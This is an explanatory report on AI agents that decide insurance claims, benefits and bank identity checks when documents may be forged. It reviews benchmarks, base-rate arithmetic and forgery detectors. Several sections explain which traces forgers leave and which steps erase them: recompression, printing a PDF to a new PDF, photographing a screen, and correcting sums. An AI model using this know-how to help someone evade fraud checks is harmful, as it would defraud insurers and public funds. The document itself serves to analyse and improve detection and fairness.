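# AI agents that decide claims and requests when the documents may be forged

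## How agents decide claims, and what can be wrong with a document

Insurers, benefit offices, pharmacies and banks decide most requests by reading documents. A driver sends in a repair invoice, a tenant sends a rent agreement, a patient sends a prescription, and a new bank customer sends a photo of a passport. Clerks used to read these with help from software that checked fixed fields, but AI agents now do part of the work. An agent here is a system built on a language model that reads a case file, uses tools such as database look-ups, and either decides the case or recommends a decision to a person. The applicant is whoever makes the request, and the issuer is the person or organization named as the document's source, such as the garage, landlord, clinic or passport office.

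The same kind of technology also makes convincing fake documents. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists business tasks that now rely on pictures. People prove their identity with a photo of a passport, banks accept images of cheques, employers reimburse expenses based on pictures of receipts, and insurers pay for damage their staff have seen only in photos. Image models such as Google's Gemini 3 can fabricate any of these pictures.

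An organisation that relies on an agent can pay out on a forged document, or turn away an honest person whose documents look odd or whose issuer never answers the phone. Measures against the first mistake tend to produce more of the second, and the people with the weakest paperwork are often the ones a refusal would hurt most.

### One claim, from upload to payment

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests how well language models decide insurance claims. The paper, by researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University, includes a worked example of a medical claim in Chinese yuan. An agent would handle such a claim roughly as follows.

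At intake, the policyholder uploads a hospital bill for 24,000 yuan and a discharge summary, and the insurer's software opens a case file. A digital file usually carries metadata, hidden details such as when someone made it and with what device or program. A specialist quoted in Insurance Times warned that insurers can strip out this evidence when they handle submissions.

Next, a vision model extracts names, dates, amounts and a diagnosis from the images. The agent may then work mainly with the extracted text, in which a misread digit looks the same as a forged one.

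Then the agent checks the facts against the policy. The worked example has ten basic propositions, each true or false, and four more for every exclusion in the contract. They fall into three groups: whether the contract and the claimant qualify, whether a covered event caused the cost, and whether the coverage terms and exclusions allow payment. All three groups have to pass. The group on the event passes when

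r4 ∧ r5 ∧ (¬r6 ∨ r7 ∨ r8)

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Here r4 stands for "a covered medical event occurred" and r5 for "the expenses are related to it, reasonable and necessary". The rest deals with the waiting period, an early stretch of the policy during which the insurer does not pay for most illness: r6 is true if the event fell inside it, r7 if an exception for accidents applies, and r8 if the policy waives the period. In the example the event did fall inside the waiting period. Only the accident exception saves the claim.

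Some of these facts are not in the uploaded papers, so the agent would query the insurer's records to learn whether the policy was in force, whether someone else has already paid part of the bill, and how much remains under the policy limit. In the example, other compensation has already been matched to 10,000 yuan of the bill and another 2,000 is not covered, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the benefit is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. If only 6,500 were left under the limit, the claimant would get 6,500. If instead the insurer had already advanced 1,000 of the 7,000, it would now transfer 6,000.

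A forger needs to change very little. Suppose the patient had an ordinary illness and altered the discharge summary to describe an accident. That changes r7 from false to true, and the benefit rises from nothing to 7,000 yuan. Or suppose the patient changed the first digit of the bill, from 24,000 to 34,000. The policy reimburses the extra 10,000 in full, so the benefit rises to 17,000, if the limit allows it. Both results follow correctly from the rules, which take the facts in the file as given.

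An industry speaker quoted by the South African site FAnews put the whole process, from first notice to payout, at under two minutes, with vision and language models extracting the data, conventional software checking coverage, and generative AI handling the more complex decisions. That figure shows what a vendor can build, but not how many insurers let an agent pay by itself. Public evidence on live systems is thin. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none that cleanly reported the time or dollar cost of a decision. None reported calibration either, which measures whether, for example, a model is right nine times in ten when it assigns 90% confidence. Gabani's explanation is that organisations can't publish much about this work without helping the people they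 are trying to catch.

Look-ups are a source of error too. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* by building a mock insurer with a database of nine tables, written guidelines, and a simulated member of staff who gave out at most two facts at a time. Thirteen models from 2025 answered between 30% and 90% of 300 tasks correctly. An applicant would reasonably expect the same file to get the same answer each time, but when the researchers repeated tasks and counted a success only if every run was correct, scores fell by up to 20%. Some of the smaller models also recommended insurance products that were not in the guidelines. The tasks concerned whom to insure and on what terms, not whom to pay, and the models are now old, so the scores matter less than the inconsistency.

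Insurance claims, benefits, prescriptions and bank identity checks go through much the same steps, but mistakes harm different people, so one level of suspicion won't suit all four. When an insurer pays a bad claim, it loses money first, and its other customers lose later through higher premiums. If it refuses a good claim, the claimant bears a loss the policy should have covered. A benefit office that wrongly approves a claim spends public money, and may demand it back years later from someone who has already spent it on rent. Its wrong refusal can leave a household with nothing to live on that month. With prescriptions, the patient can be harmed either way, since a wrong approval may supply a dangerous drug and a wrong refusal leaves an illness untreated. In bank identity checks, known in the trade as "know your customer", a wrong approval mostly hurts outsiders, such as the person whose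 identity was stolen or the victims whose money passes through the account, while a wrong refusal shuts the applicant out of ordinary banking.

### How well models decide when the papers are sound

*InsClaimBench* is the most direct evidence of how well agents decide claims when forgery isn't involved. It has 3,780 claim files on motor, property and health insurance, and more than 86,000 rule judgments. The researchers and a group of claims experts drew the rules from policy terms, law and professional knowledge, with some help from language models. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote the claim files so that the evidence settled whether each rule was met. Fixed formulas like the one above gave the correct decision and amount.

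None of the documents in these files are forged. Every file is plain text, so there are no smudged scans or missing pages either. This made the models' task easier than it would be with forged or damaged documents.

Six models took the test. On whether to pay a claim, accuracy ranged from 74.23% for Qwen3.5-27B to 80.19% for Kimi-K2.6. When the amount also had to be right, to within one currency unit or 0.01%, whichever was larger, scores ranged from 47.54% to 73.15%. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest on this joint measure, and Kimi-K2.6 dropped to 64.26%. Even the best model therefore got more than a quarter of claims wrong when the documents were clean. All six did worst on medical claims. Kimi-K2.6, for example, decided 69.91% of them correctly, compared with 86.80% of motor claims.

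Part of the reason is that small errors accumulate. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, but a file contains about 23 rules on average. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 23 right would be 0.9548 to the power of 23, or about 35%. The measured share was 36.90%. Many wrong rule judgments don't affect the payout, however. Depending on the model, between 48% and 67% of files combined a correct final decision with at least one wrong rule judgment. Conversely, GPT-5.6-Sol got the payout decision wrong in about one in seven of the files where it had judged every rule correctly.

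The researchers asked the models the rule questions and the payout question in separate requests, and the payout request did not include the earlier rule judgments. *InsClaimBench* did not test an agent that feeds its rule judgments into fixed logic and uses ordinary code for the sums. Such an agent might behave quite differently, and would probably calculate amounts more accurately.

The part most relevant to disputed documents is a set of 3,405 paired files, in which the second file differs from the first in a few selected facts. When the change should have reversed the judgment on a whole group of rules, and the model had judged the original correctly, it failed to reach the new correct answer in 29% to 40% of cases. For example, if an applicant sends a corrected hospital letter because the first one had the wrong date, the decision may not reflect the correction.

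Four human experts did far better. Working without the answer key on about a tenth of the case families, they got 96.79% of payout decisions and 96.32% of amounts right. They had some advantage, though, because they could read the texts of the individual rules, which the models did not have when they made the payout decision. Another concern is that GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote the files and took the test, but when the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the cases instead, no score moved by more than about one percentage point. Three of the six models tested are "Flash" models, which developers build for speed and low cost. Stronger models are now available, so the figures probably understate what the best current agent could do. However, real documents are messier than the synthetic ones in the test, and I would be surprised if they turned out to be easier.

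These accuracy scores also treat a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal as the same mistake, which no claimant would.

### What can be wrong with a document

A forged document appears to come from an issuer who did not issue it in that form. Someone might alter a real garage invoice for £1,200 so that it shows £4,200, or fabricate an invoice from a garage that never issued one and may not exist. The difference matters in practice because only the altered invoice has a true original in the garage's files, and most of the details on the altered version may still be correct.

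A genuine document can contain false information. If the garage itself bills £4,200 for £1,200 of work, the invoice is genuine, and the garage will confirm it. The insurer Aviva (2026) describes a small number of unscrupulous loss assessors, who handle property claims for customers, inflating repair costs and the scope of the work. Their reports can still be genuine. False information can also be an honest mistake, as when a hospital clerk types the wrong admission date.

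A genuine document can also belong to another person. An applicant may submit a borrowed passport, a neighbour's invoice for the same model of car or a stranger's photo of a flooded kitchen. Each may be accurate, but the applicant falsely implies that it concerns their own identity, car or kitchen.

A document may also be unverified, meaning that nobody has managed to check it. This describes what the checker knows, not whether the document is genuine. Every document starts out unverified, and many stay that way because the employer has closed or the clinic keeps no electronic records. An agent that treats unverified documents as probably forged will penalize people because their issuers' records are missing or hard to check.

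Last, honest people edit what they submit. They crop, brighten and sharpen photos, and ask a chatbot to put a rambling account into good English. The broker Howden, in *Fraudsters turn to AI to fake insurance claims*, tells customers never to edit a claim photo, even with a filter or a little sharpening, because an innocent change could get them flagged as fraudsters. A flag only marks a case for a closer look, but the advice shows how easily people expect it to turn into an accusation. The advice is sensible, but most people won't have read it before their accident.

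### Forgery, falsehood and fraud

A document is forged if it misrepresents where it came from, and false if its contents are untrue. Fraud requires a person who deliberately deceives in order to gain something or cause someone else a loss. Each of the three occurs without the others more often than one might expect. An agent may find evidence of forgery in a file, or a contradiction that exposes a falsehood, but intent is much harder to infer from a document.

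An honest claimant might photograph her only receipt for a £380 camera lens, find the photo blurred, and send a version sharpened with an AI tool. If every character still matches the paper receipt, the image is neither forged nor false, because the shop did issue what it shows. But some AI tools fill in detail that merely looks likely. If the tool changes £380 to £880, the image shows a receipt that the shop never printed. The image is then false, and it is also forged if forgery is defined only by origin. It is still not fraud, because she doesn't know the amount has changed.

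Calling her receipt forged is uncomfortable. Criminal law usually avoids the problem by making intent part of the offence of forgery. But an agent can't always tell intent from the image, because hers can look identical to one in which a cheat typed the 8 on purpose, and both can conflict with the shop's records in the same way. It seems better to use "forged" only for the document and to require separate evidence about the person. The agent can then record the mismatch without accusing her of anything, and ask for the blurred original.

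A harder case is a man who did buy the lens but lost the receipt, and has an image generator make a new one with the right shop, date and price. He knows the receipt is fabricated, even though everything on it is true, so he is deceiving the insurer about his evidence but not about his loss. Whether he forfeits an otherwise valid claim depends on the law that applies.

A statement written by a chatbot can be false without being forged. A claimant is the issuer of her own account, so a chatbot that rewrites it at her request forges nothing. But the chatbot may add a plausible detail, such as that she locked the door before leaving, and she may miss it when she reads the statement over. The statement is then false, though she did not intend to deceive anyone. The insurance press has started to worry about such claimants. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes,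 2026), an opinion piece from November, discusses consumers who use generative AI to find their way through a claim.

Sometimes the applicant is the victim of the forgery. In "ghost broking", fraudsters sell fake or invalid insurance policies, often through social media. Aviva notes that this leaves customers uninsured without knowing it. *How will AI impact insurance fraud*, from the comparison site Confused.com, lists typical targets: people whose first language isn't English, older people, and people who struggle to afford cover. These customers may give the agent a forged certificate in good faith.

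Much fraud needs no forged documents. Aviva describes a gang that caused a real collision and then made injury and car-hire claims worth £470,000. The case collapsed when video evidence showed that none of the witnesses who appeared in court had been at the scene. Aviva's account mentions no forged document. Home insurance fraud at the company rose 15% in 2025 and often consisted of customers exaggerating the damage or the value of their belongings in otherwise legitimate claims, so even a perfect forgery detector could pass many of them.

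### How common forged papers are

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of forged documents among all claims. The available data are counts of detected fraud of every kind, and surveys of what people suspect or would be willing to do.

The broadest British count comes from the Association of British Insurers (ABI). Hughes (2026) reported in October, in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, that insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, worth £1.34 billion, or about £14,300 each. Motor insurance accounted for 55% of these claims. Hughes gives a fall of 2.7% in the number of cases, but the ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* had put the 2024 number above 98,400, which would make the fall nearer 4.6%. The ABI may have revised the older figure. The count includes exaggerated claims and staged accidents as well as forged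 documents, and it excludes fraud that insurers didn't detect.

Aviva's figures for 2025 have caused more confusion. The company reported more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million. An entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the whole sum, "over £230 million", to fake accident scenes and documents made with AI tools. (The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.)

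According to Aviva's statement, the 18,400 claims and the £233 million cover all suspected, rather than proven, claims fraud across the company's brands. AI-doctored evidence makes up some unknown part of the £233 million. Aviva reports "a growing number" of claims with generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no figure. The record total is not directly comparable with earlier years, because 2025 was the first year in which Aviva included the Direct Line brands, having bought that insurer in July.

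Surveys about forged claims offer only opinion. The law firm Browne Jacobson cited research in December 2024 in which 94% of claims handlers suspected that at least 5% of claims involved manipulation with AI. The 5% is a guess, because handlers see the cases that look wrong to them and rarely learn the truth about the ones they let through. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, with data from December 2025 and January 2026, 55% of Generation Z consumers and 49% of millennials said they were at least somewhat likely to bend the rules by slightly editing a photo or paper for a claim, against 12% of baby boomers. Verisk sells anti-fraud products to insurers, and people who say they might edit a document may never do it. The age gap may partly reflect how normal photo editing is to younger people, and an agent that learned to suspect them because of this gap would flag many who had never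 edited anything.

### Base rates and the two kinds of error

The missing number is the base rate, the share of all cases that involve forgery. The chance that a flagged case actually involves forgery depends on this rate.

In an example with invented figures, 2% of 10,000 claims rest on forged documents. The example assumes for now that everyone who sends a forged document knows it is forged. A check flags 90% of the forged cases and 5% of the honest ones. The accuracy of real detectors varies with the kind of document.

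| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forged papers | 180 | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest applicants | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

A false negative is a forgery that the check misses, and a false positive is an honest applicant whom it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants who are flagged, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who are honest, here 490 out of 670, or 73%. People often confuse these two rates, and the confusion does harm. A manager who hears "5% false positives" may conclude that 95% of flagged applicants are cheats, when in this example 73% of them are honest.

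With b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and d for the share of forgeries that the check detects, the relation is

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b]

For the same check, the share of flagged applicants who are honest varies widely with the base rate, b. It is a third at a base rate of 10%, about half at the claims handlers' guess of 5%, and 97% at 0.2%. An insurer that doesn't know its base rate can't tell what share of its own flagged applicants are honest, however carefully a vendor has tested the detector.

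The ghost broker's customer does not fit neatly into the table because she is honest but her certificate is forged. Flagging the certificate is therefore correct, while flagging her as fraudulent is a false positive. An agent that keeps one "fraud" score per case cannot record both facts.

Genuine evidence can also be suspected of being forged. In September, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported this concern from the director of investigation at a claims firm. The specialist in Insurance Times also saw an emerging risk of claimants challenging an insurer's own digital evidence as AI-made or altered.

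## What the document itself can show

The invented check in the worked example above caught 90% of forgeries and wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants. Real checks tend to do worse, and how much worse depends on the evidence they use. A file carries evidence in its pixels, its hidden structure, its lettering, and the numbers and dates on the page. An agent can examine these quickly and without contacting anyone, so it makes sense to start with them. They sometimes show that someone altered a document, but they can't show that the garage or hospital issued it. The agent needs the issuer to confirm that.

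### Pixels and compression

Most photos of documents are JPEG files. To save space, JPEG software cuts a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each square with 64 numbers for coarser and finer patterns of light and dark. It then divides each number by a fixed value and rounds the result. The 64 divisors form the file's quantization table.

This rounding leaves a trace that can survive a second save. Suppose the first save uses a divisor of 5 for one pattern, so that every value becomes a multiple of 5. Someone then edits the picture and saves it with a divisor of 3. The old values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 turn into 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. An amount the editor typed in has been saved only once and doesn't show these gaps, so a detector can distinguish it from the rest of the page.

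Genuine files also have varied compression histories, because phones, scanners and software compress images in different ways. *DocQT* (Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,455 images from the French insurer MAIF, which receives more than 100,000 claim documents a month. The images had 859 different quantization tables, which set how an image is compressed. The public collections that researchers use to train and test detectors have between one and six each.

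To measure the effect, the researchers trained FFDN, a detector that reads the quantization table directly, once with standard compression settings and once with MAIF's tables. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered pixels the detector finds with the share of pixels it flags that are actually altered (1 is perfect). On DocTamper, a large collection of automatically altered documents, the standard version scored 0.927, but only 0.708 after the researchers recompressed the test images with MAIF's tables. Training on those tables raised that score to 0.853. A second detector, which doesn't read the table, gained nothing from the same training.

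Retraining also reduced false alarms. On genuine MAIF documents, the standard version wrongly marked 0.056% of pixels and the retrained version 0.015%, a roughly fourfold reduction under the same test condition. The paper reports a reduction of nearly ten times, but that figure compares two different test conditions. An insurer would also need to know how many documents contain wrongly marked pixels. The same average could come from a few specks on every page or from a large patch on a few pages, and the large patches would be much worse for the people whose documents were affected.

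Skilled manual editing is a bigger problem. No version of either detector scored above 0.074 on a collection of documents that professional editors had altered by hand. Detectors for forged identity documents show the same weakness. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on these forgeries, describes a 2025 competition in which none of the 26 teams' systems could reliably locate changes to small text fields once the forger had blended the edges into the background.

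A forger can also print the altered page, or display it on a screen, and photograph it. The new photo has its own compression history, which may hide the edit. It may also show interference patterns from the screen or tiny dots from the printer, and detectors for identity cards check for both. These marks on a passport photo suggest that the applicant had no original to photograph. But many honest people would send a photo of a screen if their employer only provides payslips online.

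Some of the alterations that a detector correctly finds are innocent. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues mention highlighting, annotations and watermarks on legitimate documents.

### Inside a PDF

A PDF from a bank usually stores characters, fonts and positions rather than a picture of the page, usually along with metadata. Some programs save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the earlier version in place, so an examiner may be able to recover an amount that was changed. A forger who covers an amount with a white box and types a new one may leave the old characters underneath. Software can find them by comparing the stored text with what a reader sees on the page.

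*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that combines several signs of this kind and that its developers tested on medical certificates. In the study's own forged pay stubs, the editing tool had replaced the employee's name on the page but left the old name in the PDF's bookmarks. None of the people who reviewed the files mentioned this, perhaps because their software didn't display bookmarks. An agent that reads the whole file could find the old name with a text search.

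This evidence is easy to erase. Printing a PDF to a new PDF typically produces a file with a new date and no earlier versions. A careful forger will do this, and so will an honest applicant who merges three payslips into one file because the upload form accepts only one. Unusual metadata is therefore weak evidence by itself, but an old amount underneath the new one is strong evidence of an edit.

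Some image generators add a watermark or a C2PA record, which is signed metadata about how a file was made. Das and colleagues warn that converting the file can remove these marks, and that a forger can remove them too. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is genuine. Finding a mark shows only that an AI tool handled the image, and an honest claimant may have used one to sharpen a blurred receipt for her camera lens.

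### Lettering and layout

Someone who types a new date over an old one often gets the font, weight or spacing slightly wrong. The older checks in Das and colleagues' survey measure the height, tilt and thickness of each character and the alignment of lines. These checks work on crude edits, but a forger who copies digits from a genuine document of the same type gets the lettering right and may leave traces only where the copied patch meets its new background.

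Image generators now imitate the surrounding font, but their success depends on the script. Das and colleagues tried 200 times to have AI models replace text on identity cards in English, Chinese and Bengali. The models formed the characters properly in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali. A check of the lettering would therefore find far more errors on a forged Bengali card than on a forged English one. Image models are improving quickly, so this advantage may not last.

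Lettering also varies in genuine documents, because printers wear out and software substitutes another font when the original is missing. A detector trained on few genuine documents in a script may flag an ordinary feature of that script as a sign of forgery.

### Sums, dates and account numbers

The figures in a forged document may be inconsistent even when the image shows no sign of editing. Suppose the garage invoice for £1,200 lists £700 for parts, £300 for labour and £200 of VAT at 20%. If a forger changes only the total to £4,200, the figures no longer add up. The forger could fix this by raising the parts to £3,200 and the VAT to £700. Language models can easily work out such changes, so checking the arithmetic mostly catches careless forgers.

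Comparing a document with others can catch more forgeries. For *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) worked with police document examiners in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, whose system contains rules written as short programs. One rule checks whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country, and another checks whether the document number is unique in the database. The most elaborate rule collects all documents of the same type and fits a line to their numbers and issue dates, because many offices number documents in sequence. A passport with a 2019 issue date and a number from the 2023 range would stand out.

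The researchers stress that a document can fail one of these rules and still be genuine. Clerks make typing errors, and offices sometimes open on a holiday. The researchers also asked small language models to write new rules from plain descriptions. Even after training on the police system's code, no model produced exactly the right output in more than 30% of attempts, or 50% when the researchers ignored one recurring programming error. These models had only 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably do much better. Someone should still test each new rule on genuine documents before it affects an applicant.

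*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026), which describes the third-placed system in a forgery detection contest, gives a longer checklist. It includes totals that don't match their parts, birth dates in the future, bank account numbers in the wrong format for their country, unexpected mixtures of scripts, and names with two spellings. A future birth date must be a mistake or a forgery, but two spellings are routine for people whose names were originally written in Arabic or Cyrillic letters. An agent that gives both items the same weight will flag many migrants.

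### What three loan reviewers noticed

Ren and colleagues tested whether experienced people notice such things. They started with 47 genuine PDFs that banks, brokers, card companies, employers and payroll firms had issued to one person. AI coding agents used a PDF editing tool to replace that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, leaving all amounts, dates and balances unchanged. This produced 134 forged PDFs in three packages.

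Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one package for $25 or $30. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files. They marked each file "clear", "suspicious" or "insufficient information" and gave their reasons. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear".

The researchers had the originals, so they could check whether a reviewer's reason referred to something an edit had changed. It did in 14 judgements (10.6%), all of which concerned numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement.

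| Disagreement in the file's identifying numbers | Judgements | Concern traceable to an edit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only with another file in the package | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers never correctly identified an edit from a document's appearance. They wrote that the transactions on some savings statements looked cropped or edited and that the backgrounds were inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements have the same shaded bands and layout. They suspected three more files for purely financial reasons. One showed a large transfer, which came from a matured deposit, another showed zero balances because the account was empty, and the third was a tax form with amounts below one dollar. All of these features were in the genuine documents, so an honest applicant could have faced the same suspicion.

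The 10.6% figure is weak evidence about loan reviewers in general, because the study had only three. Each saw a different package, so we can't tell whether a reviewer was less observant or had a harder package. The study included no unaltered files, so it could not measure a false positive rate. Only the first author judged which concerns were traceable to an edit. Some of the authors work for Scam.ai, which develops tools for detecting forged documents and would benefit from a finding that people detect them poorly.

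The forgeries were also easier to catch because the researchers knowingly left in mismatched numbers from their editing. A forger who used consistent numbers would have removed the clues behind all 14 concerns, though the reviewers might then have noticed something else.

The middle row of the table is the most interesting for an agent, because a program can easily compare identifying numbers across more than 40 files, which is tedious for a person. It would have found many of the mismatches the reviewers missed. It would also have found harmless ones, since Ren and colleagues point out that honest applicants have several accounts, change address, and receive documents that hide different digits of the same number. They didn't measure how many honest applicants such a comparison would flag.

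### Models that write forensic reports

A multimodal model, which takes both images and text, can check for visual and logical faults together and explain them in words. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) built one that lists visual oddities, then contradictions in the text, then checks the two lists against each other and writes a report. Their example is a doctored baseball card. It prints a batting average of .381, but the 135 hits in 480 attempts on the same card give .281. It also says the player was born in 1987 and turned professional in 1992, which would mean starting at age five.

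DocShield gave the correct verdict on 91.4% of images in its developers' own test, compared with 78.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were much worse at showing where the forgery was. On the usual measure, which divides the overlap between the marked and altered regions by their combined area, DocShield averaged 32.4% and Gemini 5.3%. Either system can therefore give the right verdict but direct a human checker to the wrong part of the page.

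On another test set, T-SROIE, Gemini appeared to detect 99.9% of forgeries, but its overlap with the altered areas was only 0.2%. The inventory in *DocQT* lists every image in T-SROIE as altered, so a program that called everything forged would score 100%. The 99.9% doesn't measure how often Gemini calls genuine documents forged, so it is useless to an insurer, most of whose documents are presumably genuine.

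The written explanations call for caution too. Gemini and another language model wrote the reference explanations for DocShield's training set, and the scoring rewards similarity to them. A high score means that an explanation resembles what those models wrote. The stated reason may still be false, or may not have led to the verdict.

Some reasons for flagging a document are poor even when it really is forged. *SEED* (2026), a paper on a similar system, prints a sample report that gives a document a risk score of 73, partly because a meeting at 5:00 a.m. "contradicts standard business practice". The report also notes that the letters "a.m." are misaligned, which is evidence about the document itself. The objection to the hour reflects only the model's assumptions about normal working hours, and it could lead to a genuine document from a baker or a night nurse being flagged.

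Koltsov and colleagues used a conventional detector to mark suspicious areas, one language model to discard the likely false alarms, and a second to read the text for contradictions and write the report. They found that the detector regularly raised false alarms on stamps, seals, logos, formulas and blank margins, so they told the first language model to ignore such areas. This should spare honest applicants false alarms over official stamps, but it may also let a forged stamp through.

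Das and colleagues tested nine systems, including general-purpose models and specialised detectors, on 136 photos of genuine identity cards and 560 photos of fakes that they had forged with AI and printed on plastic. At its ordinary setting, GPT-5 accepted 37% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the genuine cards. When the researchers made the threshold strict enough that only 1% of fakes passed, all nine systems rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards. They ran the general-purpose models in June 2026, and nobody has yet repeated the test with the stronger models released since.

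### How detectors handle AI-generated documents

Developers train AI image detectors mostly on photos of people, objects and landscapes. In *Beyond Natural Images* (September 2026), Fu, Yan and colleagues tested six detectors on images of documents. They took 545 camera photos of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 ordinary photos. They then used the same image generators to redraw both groups, changing some images lightly and others almost completely. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of real images passed.

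The strongest detector, DDA, caught 72.7% of generated images of ordinary scenes but only 59.4% of generated documents. Three other detectors also did worse on documents than on ordinary photos, and the remaining two caught fewer than one in five images of either kind. DDA's 59.4% is an average over several generators and settings. It caught 23% of the documents made with one generator at a light setting and 95% of those made with an older generator.

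AI-generated documents are hard to detect partly because most of a page is blank, and a generator leaves fewer traces on white paper than around letters and table lines. When Fu and colleagues tested small regions separately, the detector DDA caught 44.6% of those without text and 63.1% of those with dense text.

Text also affects which genuine images get flagged. To let 95% of genuine regions pass, a detector called B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 where there was no text and 0.214 where text was dense. If an insurer set the threshold using contracts dense with text and then applied it to receipts with little text, it could flag far more than 5% of the genuine receipts.

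The researchers also built a larger collection, AIGDoc, in which half the images in each group are real. Many of its fakes are closer to actual fraud because an AI tool changed only an amount, date or key term. On photographed documents edited with Google's Nano-Banana-2, DDA was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Across the whole collection, the best existing detector averaged 70.2%. A detector the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3%, but it also scored 50% on digital files edited with Nano-Banana-2.

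DDA's worst result was an accuracy of 23.9%, on files that had been digital from the start, such as a statement downloaded from a bank's website, when the fakes were made with another tool, Qwen-Image-Edit. Because half the files were genuine, accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine files passed. The two shares add up to 47.8%, so DDA flagged at least 52% of the genuine files as fake. Its threshold cannot have been set for files of this kind, since passing 95% of genuine files would guarantee an accuracy of at least 47.5%. An organisation that installs a detector with its default settings could also end up with a threshold that doesn't suit its files.

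### What a flag is worth

DDA's rates on photographed documents can replace the invented ones in the earlier example. Suppose again that 2% of 10,000 documents are forged, and that both kinds resemble those in Fu and colleagues' test. DDA would flag about 119 of the 200 forgeries and 490 of the 9,800 genuine documents. Of the 609 flagged documents, 119, or about 19.5%, would be forged.

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence without the base rate. It divides the chance of a flag for a forged document by the chance of a flag for a genuine one:

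likelihood ratio = 0.594 / 0.05 ≈ 11.9

Multiplying the odds of forgery before the check by this number gives the odds after it. The odds start at 2 to 98, or about 0.0204, and rise to about 0.243, which is again a probability of 19.5%. The flag makes forgery much more likely, but about four in five flagged documents are still genuine.

Suppose poor scans doubled the false positive rate to 10% while DDA caught as many forgeries as before.

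| False positive rate | Forged and flagged | Genuine and flagged | Share of flagged documents that are forged | Likelihood ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 119 | 490 | 19.5% | 11.9 |
| 10% | 119 | 980 | 10.8% | 5.9 |

The same flag would be half as strong a sign of forgery if the document came from someone with a bad scanner. If an agent reports only "flagged", whoever reads its recommendation can't see this difference.

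Passing the check isn't very reassuring either. At the 5% rate, 81 of the 9,391 unflagged documents are forged, or about 0.9%, compared with 2% before the check.

Applicants usually send several documents, so an honest applicant is more likely to get a false flag than any single document is. If each document had a 5% chance of a false flag and errors were independent, an honest applicant with five documents would have a 23% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). With 47 documents, the size of the largest package in the loan study, the chance would be 91%. In practice, one person's scans tend to share the same faults, so false flags would fall on fewer people, some of whom would get many.

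The same clustering limits what a second check can add. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 11.9, would raise the probability of forgery from 2% to about 74%. But two detectors that both react to heavy compression may make the same mistake, and if they always agreed, the probability would stay at 19.5%. An account number that contradicts another document supports a pixel flag better than a second pixel detector would, because the contradiction has different causes.

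A detector's results depend on where someone sets its threshold. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tested detectors on photographs. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the detector TruFor caught 93.5% of manipulated images but also flagged 81.9% of authentic ones. Another detector flagged every image, manipulated or authentic. F1 doesn't count authentic images that are correctly passed, so it can favour a detector that flags almost everything. With a threshold that balanced the two error rates, TruFor caught 59.8% of manipulated images and wrongly flagged 28.9% of authentic ones.

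A safer method sets the threshold using only genuine images. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes one that scores 5,000 of them, sorts the scores from low to high and uses the 4,751st as the threshold. About 5% of later genuine images should then score higher, but only if they resemble the original 5,000. If creases and bad light raise the score, an insurer that calibrates on clean office scans will flag more than 5% of genuine receipts that are creased and photographed in a kitchen.

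### Bad scans, cheap phones and unfamiliar documents

It is hard to establish how often detectors flag genuine bills, statements and letters across different phones, scan qualities and languages. Published error rates of this kind may not exist, and the available evidence is indirect.

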